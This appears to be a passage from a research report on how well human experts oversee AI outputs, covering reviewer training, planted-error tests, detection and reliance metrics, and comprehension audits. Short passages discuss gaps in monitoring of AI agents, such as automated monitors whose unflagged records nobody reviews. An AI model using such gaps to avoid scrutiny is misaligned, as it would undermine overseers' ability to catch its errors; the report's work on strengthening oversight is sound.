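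Instructors should also explain the errors afterwards. *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025) combined studies in which people learned from worked examples that contained mistakes. People learned more when someone explained the mistake or prompted them to explain it themselves. These studies measured how well people learned a subject, so the result may not apply to catching AI errors. But it takes little effort to ask a reviewer to explain a planted error before the next case.

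### Learning where a particular model goes wrong

Reviewers could also learn which tasks a given model does badly. GPT-4o answered 89.3% of the factual exam questions correctly, but 30.4% of the evaluation questions. Someone who rejected every answer to an evaluation question without reading it would have been right about 70% of the time, which is better than the trainees did overall. In Xu and colleagues' study, the image-reading AI tended to do better than people when the signs of a disease were subtle, and worse when the symptoms were unusual or the image contained something unexpected.

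Yu and colleagues' radiologists had a short lesson of this kind. Before the experiment, they saw example predictions from the AI they would be using. Inaccurate predictions still made them less accurate. Every radiologist had the lesson, so we can't tell whether it helped, but it did not solve the problem. A few examples may not be enough to reveal a pattern in the AI's errors. A list of known weaknesses with the error rate for each might work better, though someone would have to update it whenever the model changed.

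### Tracing claims and judging one's own confidence

Reviewers who need to check sources can practise on outputs in which some citations don't support the claims they're cited for. In the example of surgery after a brain bleed, a good exercise would be to give reviewers the AI's answer and both trial reports, and ask them which operation the trials tested. The exercise should also include answers that omit a relevant trial. Otherwise, reviewers may learn only to confirm what the answer says. Doing that made participants in Recchia and colleagues' study more confident in wrong answers.

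None of the training experiments described here tested source-tracing drills. Some indirect evidence suggests that practice helps, since the people who checked facts for Google DeepMind became noticeably more accurate over several rounds without taking a course. But accuracy may also have risen because the more skilled people were the ones who came back for later rounds.

Another exercise teaches reviewers how far to trust their own judgment. They state how sure they are of each decision and later find out how often they were right at each level of confidence. Someone who is right only 60% of the time when they say "90% sure" should ask for a second opinion more often.

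It takes many cases to tell whether a reviewer is overconfident. A reviewer who says "90% sure" 30 times and is right 24 times (80%) may not be, since someone with perfectly accurate confidence would do that badly about 7% of the time. The mix of cases also matters. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial made people more likely to miss rare targets, perhaps because it kept reminding them that there was usually nothing to find. Feedback sessions should therefore contain many more errors than ordinary work.

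### When AI makes the expert worse

Training may have little lasting effect if reviewers then lose their skills by leaving the work to AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations done without AI before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards.

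A plausible explanation is that the doctors had got used to the AI pointing out growths and searched less well without it. But the study compared two periods, and Sánchez classes it as open to other explanations. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. The share of patients in whom doctors find adenomas also varies greatly from place to place. In two randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy, it was 40.4% and 20.3% for doctors working without AI. The six-point fall is small compared with that difference, so even a modest change in the patients could have contributed to it.

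If the fall was real, the doctors could have lost skill or become less attentive. A doctor who has stopped searching carefully might recover within days of being reminded, while one who has forgotten what a flat adenoma looks like would need retraining. Following the same doctors for a few months after they stopped using AI would help distinguish the two.

The loss also has to be weighed against the benefit of the AI. In the same two trials, AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 14.4 and 8.8 percentage points. If AI adds g points when doctors use it, and dependence on it costs them l points when they don't, patients as a whole benefit as long as the share of examinations with AI is greater than

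l / (g + l)

With a loss of 6 points, that is 29% for the larger gain and 41% for the smaller one. This assumes that doctors who have lost some skill still do as well with AI as the doctors in the trials. It also treats all adenomas alike, although the extra ones found in the trial with the larger gain were mostly small. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients got cancer.

The average is less reassuring for oversight. Reviewers rely on their unaided skill to notice growths the AI has missed, so a hospital could find more adenomas overall while its doctors got worse at catching the AI's mistakes. It could monitor this by having doctors do some examinations without AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, it would need about 820 of these examinations before the change and another 820 after it, which is more than a small clinic could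 do alone.

For most written work, unaided practice is easier to arrange. A doctor can write down a diagnosis before opening the AI's answer, or draft one note in ten from scratch. Nobody yet knows how much unaided practice is needed to preserve a skill.

### A sample training plan

The plan below would take a new reviewer about eight hours, plus some time each month. These times are only examples. A part of the plan counts as tested if one of the experiments above used it as training and measured the results against an alternative.

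| Part | What the reviewer does | Time | Tested or untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Reviews past AI outputs with known errors, so that the organisation can decide how much guidance to give | 1 hour | Untested for AI review. Education research supports matching guidance to skill |
| AI basics | Learns how the system produces its output and why fluent text can be wrong | 1 hour | Untested. Doctors with 20 hours of training still followed wrong advice, but there was no untrained group |
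| Practice with failures | Works with the AI on cases that include false statements, wrong conclusions and omissions | 2 hours | Tested on simulated industrial plants, where it reduced omissions but not acceptance of wrong diagnoses. Untested on written AI outputs |
| Explaining the errors | Says why each error was wrong, then reads an expert's explanation | 1 hour | Tested for learning a subject. Untested for finding AI errors |
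| The model's weak points | Studies the tasks on which this model fails most often | 1 hour | Untested. Radiologists who saw sample predictions were still misled |
| Tracing claims | Compares claims with their sources and looks for evidence the AI left out | 2 hours | Untested |
| Confidence feedback | States a confidence level for each decision and later sees how often it was justified | 30 minutes a month | Untested |
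| Work without AI | Completes some cases before seeing any AI output | A few cases a month | Untested as a way to preserve skill |

Reviewers who do well on the entry test could skip the basics and go straight to the failures. The instructor should give beginners a checklist and let experienced reviewers work without one unless they start missing things.

An organisation can test the plan on its own staff by training a randomly chosen half of the reviewers first. Both halves then review the same new outputs, some with planted errors, before the second half starts its training. The organisation should count false alarms as well as the errors reviewers catch. Repeating the test a few months later would show whether the benefit lasted.

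## Measuring whether expert oversight works

An organisation can tell whether such training helped only if it measures its reviewers well. The easiest figure to collect is how often experts accept the AI's output, because review software records every approval, but it is a poor measure. If 95% of outputs are correct, a reviewer who approves everything is right 95% of the time and catches no errors. The Ghanaian extension officers' 86% acceptance rate could likewise reflect good drafts, missed errors or both.

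Agreement rates can mislead in the same way. Abou Mrad and colleagues give an invented example in which an AI judge agrees with clinicians on 90 of 100 notes. In the other ten, it passes five unsafe notes and flags five safe ones. If 50 of the 100 notes are unsafe, the judge has caught 90% of them, but if only five are unsafe, it has caught none. The same arithmetic would apply to a human reviewer.

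### Errors caught and advice followed

An organisation can measure oversight better by using cases where it knows the right answer and recording what the expert thinks before they see the AI's answer. The table shows invented counts for 1,000 diagnoses.

| AI's answer | Expert's first answer | Cases | Expert then accepted the AI's answer | Expert then rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 750 | 750 | 0 |
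| Right | Wrong | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 18 | 2 |

The expert rejected 20 of the AI's 50 wrong answers, a detection rate of 40%, and 60 of its 950 right answers, a false-alarm rate of 6.3%.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two more measures. *Relative AI reliance* is how often the expert switched to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, here in 140 of 200 cases (70%). *Relative self-reliance* is how often the expert kept their answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong, here in 18 of 30 cases (60%).

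Neither measure counts cases in which the expert and the AI were both wrong from the start, because an expert who already agrees with the AI may not be relying on it. This makes sense for studying reliance, but 18 of the 30 errors that got past this expert were of that kind, and they would harm patients just as much as the other 12. An organisation therefore also needs the detection rate.

The two reliance measures also have to be read together, since someone who never changes an answer scores 100% on self-reliance and 0% on AI reliance. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones, with advice from an AI that was wrong on half of the test reviews. People who saw no explanations scored 29.6% on AI reliance and 71.9% on self-reliance. They therefore gave up a right answer for a wrong one 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they gave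 up a wrong answer for a right one. They mostly kept their first answers and could barely tell good advice from bad, although the researchers take the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, people did a little better, switching to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time.

Psychologists separate these two things, the ability to tell right from wrong and the readiness to object, with signal detection theory. Its measure of ability is

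d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. For the expert in the table, d′ is about 1.28. An equally able but more suspicious expert might catch 70% of the errors and reject about 23% of the good answers. A warning to be careful may only turn the first expert into the second, while a real gain in skill would raise d′.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies this theory to AI advice. It warns that two AI designs can produce the same accuracy while changing how much evidence people demand, and reports that domain expertise does not prevent this. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), accepting advice more readily improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can harm them when it is less accurate. Researchers have not settled on one set of measures, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026)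 finds little work on whether the existing ones are valid across fields. Publishing the counts is safest because readers can calculate any of these measures from them.

### A planted-error test

Suppose a hospital takes 380 old AI outputs that its specialists have confirmed are correct, adds 20 with planted errors, and gives all 400 to a reviewer. The reviewer catches 12 of the 20 errors, a detection rate of 60%. With so few errors, this estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 39% to 78%.

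If 5% of the AI's real outputs contain errors and the reviewer catches 60% of them, then 5% × 0.4, or 2% of all outputs, will still be wrong after review. Across the whole interval, the figure could be anywhere from 1.1% to 3.1%. More planted errors would narrow the range:

| Planted errors | Errors caught | 95% interval for the detection rate | Outputs still wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
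| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% | 1.1% to 3.1% |
| 50 | 30 | 46% to 72% | 1.4% to 2.7% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% | 1.5% to 2.5% |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% | 1.8% to 2.2% |

Twenty planted errors are enough to identify a reviewer who catches almost none of them. About 100 give a useful estimate of a reviewer's catch rate for most purposes, but comparing two rates takes more. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 75% after training, a hospital would need about 150 planted errors before the training and another 150 after it.

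Several reviewers can share the work, but this produces an estimate only for the team, not for each person. The errors also have to differ. If 20 reviewers all look for the same five errors, the hospital gets 100 results, but one unusually obscure error would lower the whole team's score.

At a realistic error rate of 5%, a test with 100 planted errors requires 2,000 outputs. Planting errors more densely would shorten the test but probably overstate the detection rate, because people find a larger share of targets when targets are common. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare.

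The order of the errors matters too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a silent defect, meaning one that caused no visible failure. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but an obvious planted error may make reviewers more alert to the next one. Participants were often very confident after missing a defect, so asking reviewers how well they did cannot replace testing them.

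### Errors that look real

Airports have long experience with planted errors. Software inserts pictures of guns, bombs and knives into X-ray images of real luggage and records how many the security staff find. Under EU rules, many airports send staff with low scores for extra training and don't let them screen again until they pass a test.

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of these images from one European airport. About 34% looked wrong. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed a weapon where no attacker would hide it, such as a gun lying on a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

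The airport's screeners found 88% of the inserted threats. If they found every unrealistic one, they found only about 82% of the rest. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the system still serves its purpose, which seems fair. But a reviewer who learns to spot fakes may score well without getting better at the job.

Errors planted in text can have similar flaws. If someone changes a dose in one sentence of an AI's answer but not in another, a reviewer can catch the contradiction without knowing the right dose. Mistakes the AI really made are better material, but the hospital will know only about the ones somebody caught, which may be easier to spot than average. The hospital should also include omissions among the test errors, and use old cases or block the altered outputs so that nobody acts on them.

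Regulators could ask for such tests. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts two ways of checking whether an organisation meets the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has had training and whether there is a stop button, but it would not measure how well the overseer detects errors. An empirical test would measure this by having overseers monitor a system for a set time and counting the wrong outputs they catch. In its audit guidance *Human review*, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, lists "mystery shopping" as an option for making sure that human review is meaningful. In this form of empirical test, reviewers receive deliberately misleading information.

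### Checking what reviewers approved

A planted-error test covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. To find the others, the organisation should have another expert review a random sample of approved outputs. If the second expert finds four errors in a sample of 200, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.8% to 5%.

The second expert should not know that a colleague has approved the outputs, or how any AI judge rated them. Mixing in some rejected outputs helps hide the colleague's approval. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend blind review for AI judges, including a random sample of cases where the judge and clinician agreed, because both may have made the same mistake.

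Even a blind reviewer misses some errors, so the number they find is a minimum. Two experts who read the same outputs separately can estimate how many errors both have missed. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds ten, and six of these are the same. The first expert found six of the second's ten, which suggests that the first detects 60% of errors and that there are 12 / 0.6, or 20, in total. Together they found 16, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, because an error that is hard for one expert to find tends to be hard for the other. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* points out that the rarity of errors can lead reviewers to make the same mistakes.

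A random sample is especially important where people see only what an AI has flagged. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites figures from Anthropic, whose automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week, or one to two in every thousand. Staff read about 50 of the flagged records, which can't show them what the monitors failed to flag.

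Errors found after review also help measure how well the review worked. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest that AI companies record how people reviewed each AI-generated output and whether any defect emerged during the review, afterwards, or only once the output was in use. If reviewers found 30 defects and another 10 emerged later, the review caught at most 75% of them, because others may still be undiscovered.

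### Expert alone, AI alone and both together

A reviewer can have a respectable detection rate and still make the results worse than the AI's alone. In the table of 1,000 diagnoses, the expert's first answers were right in 780 cases (78%) and the AI's in 950 (95%). After seeing the AI's answers, the expert corrected 18 of the AI's errors but replaced 60 of its right answers with wrong ones, which left 908 correct diagnoses (90.8%). The AI helped the expert, but the hospital would have had more correct diagnoses from the AI alone. A study that only compares experts with and without AI can't detect this loss.

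Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. The combination did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

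The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One group of researchers had tested the same setup on different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
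| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This would be discouraging for scalable oversight, where the AI is supposed to be better at the task than the person. But in more than 95% of the systems studied, the person heard the AI's advice and made the final decision, and other arrangements may do better. Comparing the combination with whichever of the person or the AI scored higher alone also slightly understates how well the combination does, because when the two are about equally good, the higher score is usually partly luck.

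Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since used AI agents to repeat their analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the comparisons, or about 9%, included the AI alone, so most researchers still leave out the measurement that matters here. The agents may have misread some papers, since Vaccaro and colleagues checked only samples of 30 at each stage.

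In *AutoAnalysis*, people and AI together did better when they handled different parts of the work. Jain and colleagues similarly beat the AI alone by sending people only the cases it was unsure about. Combining separate opinions can also work. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of doctors and AI models did better than either alone because the doctors and models made different mistakes.

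An organisation can run the three-way comparison on its own cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 91% and 95%, it would need about 630 cases for each arrangement, or fewer if all three use the same cases. It should also compare serious errors separately. If the 18 errors the expert corrected would have been fatal and the 60 new ones were harmless, the hospital should keep the expert despite the lower average.

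### When experts disagree about the right answer

All these measures require a right answer, and experts often disagree about what it is. HealthBench is a large collection of test cases for medical AI where physicians judge whether an answer meets given criteria. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and pairs of physicians agreed 55% to 75% of the time in one part of the benchmark.

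Disagreement limits how well any reviewer can score. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a right answer and each expert finds it with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

If two experts agree 75% of the time, *q*, the probability that each is right, is about 85%. A perfect reviewer marked against one expert's answers would therefore appear to be wrong about 15% of the time. If the experts agree 55% of the time, that apparent error rate rises to about 34%.

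A panel of experts is a better standard than a single expert. Abou Mrad and colleagues mention an AI that reads photographs of the retina, which researchers tested against the majority view of at least seven eye specialists. If each specialist is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of seven is right about 99% of the time, but a vote won't correct a misconception they all share. When the actual outcome will become known, it is better to wait and check the AI against that. Abou Mrad and colleagues also describe a surgical risk calculator built on the recorded outcomes of 1.4 million patients.

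Experts sometimes disagree because a question has no single right answer. Abou Mrad and colleagues distinguish between disagreements where one expert has made a mistake, such as over whether a note kept an emergency instruction, and those where both may have a point, such as over whether a note is complete enough. Experts should discuss and resolve the first kind. For the second, the organisation should keep the whole range of opinions and check whether the reviewer's falls within it. In an audit of 124 urology consultations, three specialists reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings mattered, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which specialist's judgement the researchers used.

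It also helps to find out why experts disagree. If the case description is ambiguous, they need more information, and if the criterion is vague, it needs rewriting. Planting errors in outputs avoids much of this problem because the tester knows what changed. The organisation should still show each planted error to several experts before using it, and drop it if any of them doesn't consider it an error. It should also recheck false alarms, since an expert's objection to a supposedly correct output may turn out to be right.

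### Testing whether people understand the work

A scientist can approve a sound AI-generated result without understanding it, and detection rates would not show this. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose a direct test of understanding in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They designed it for companies that build advanced AI, where AI now writes most of the code and does a growing share of the research.

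An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, and studies it. The auditor then calls in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of up to 90 minutes, similar to the oral defence of a thesis. They must explain how the work is designed, why they made the main decisions, how it can fail and what they found. They can use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions. Each important part needs at least one person who understands it. Nobody has to explain why the AI model behaves as it does, since researchers generally don't know.

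The team passes, passes with conditions or fails. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands the work. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if 25% of a company's projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, 90 audits are needed for the same chance.

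Nobody has tried the audits, so there is no direct evidence that they work. The paper cites an older experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. The prospect of an audit might therefore make researchers more careful.

Human review of code appears to be getting thinner. Bodkin and colleagues analysed proposed code changes in more than 2,000 open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of comments from human reviewers per thousand lines fell by 64% for changes that showed signs of AI use and by 54% for the rest. By the end of that period, the typical regular contributor was submitting 183% more code. Each contributor's code therefore still gets roughly as many comments as before, spread over almost three times as much code. Comments are only a proxy for understanding, and some of the extra code may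 be routine and need fewer of them.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits at one company, which would take two auditors about three months. The auditors would grade separately, and the researchers hope they will agree at least 90% of the time. If the auditors found few gaps, the pilot could not show whether the staff understood their work well or the audits were too easy to pass. To help distinguish the two, the pilot could include volunteers who defend a project after reading only an AI's summary of it, without telling the auditors who the volunteers are. If the volunteers passed as often as the people who had done the work, the audit would not be measuring understanding.
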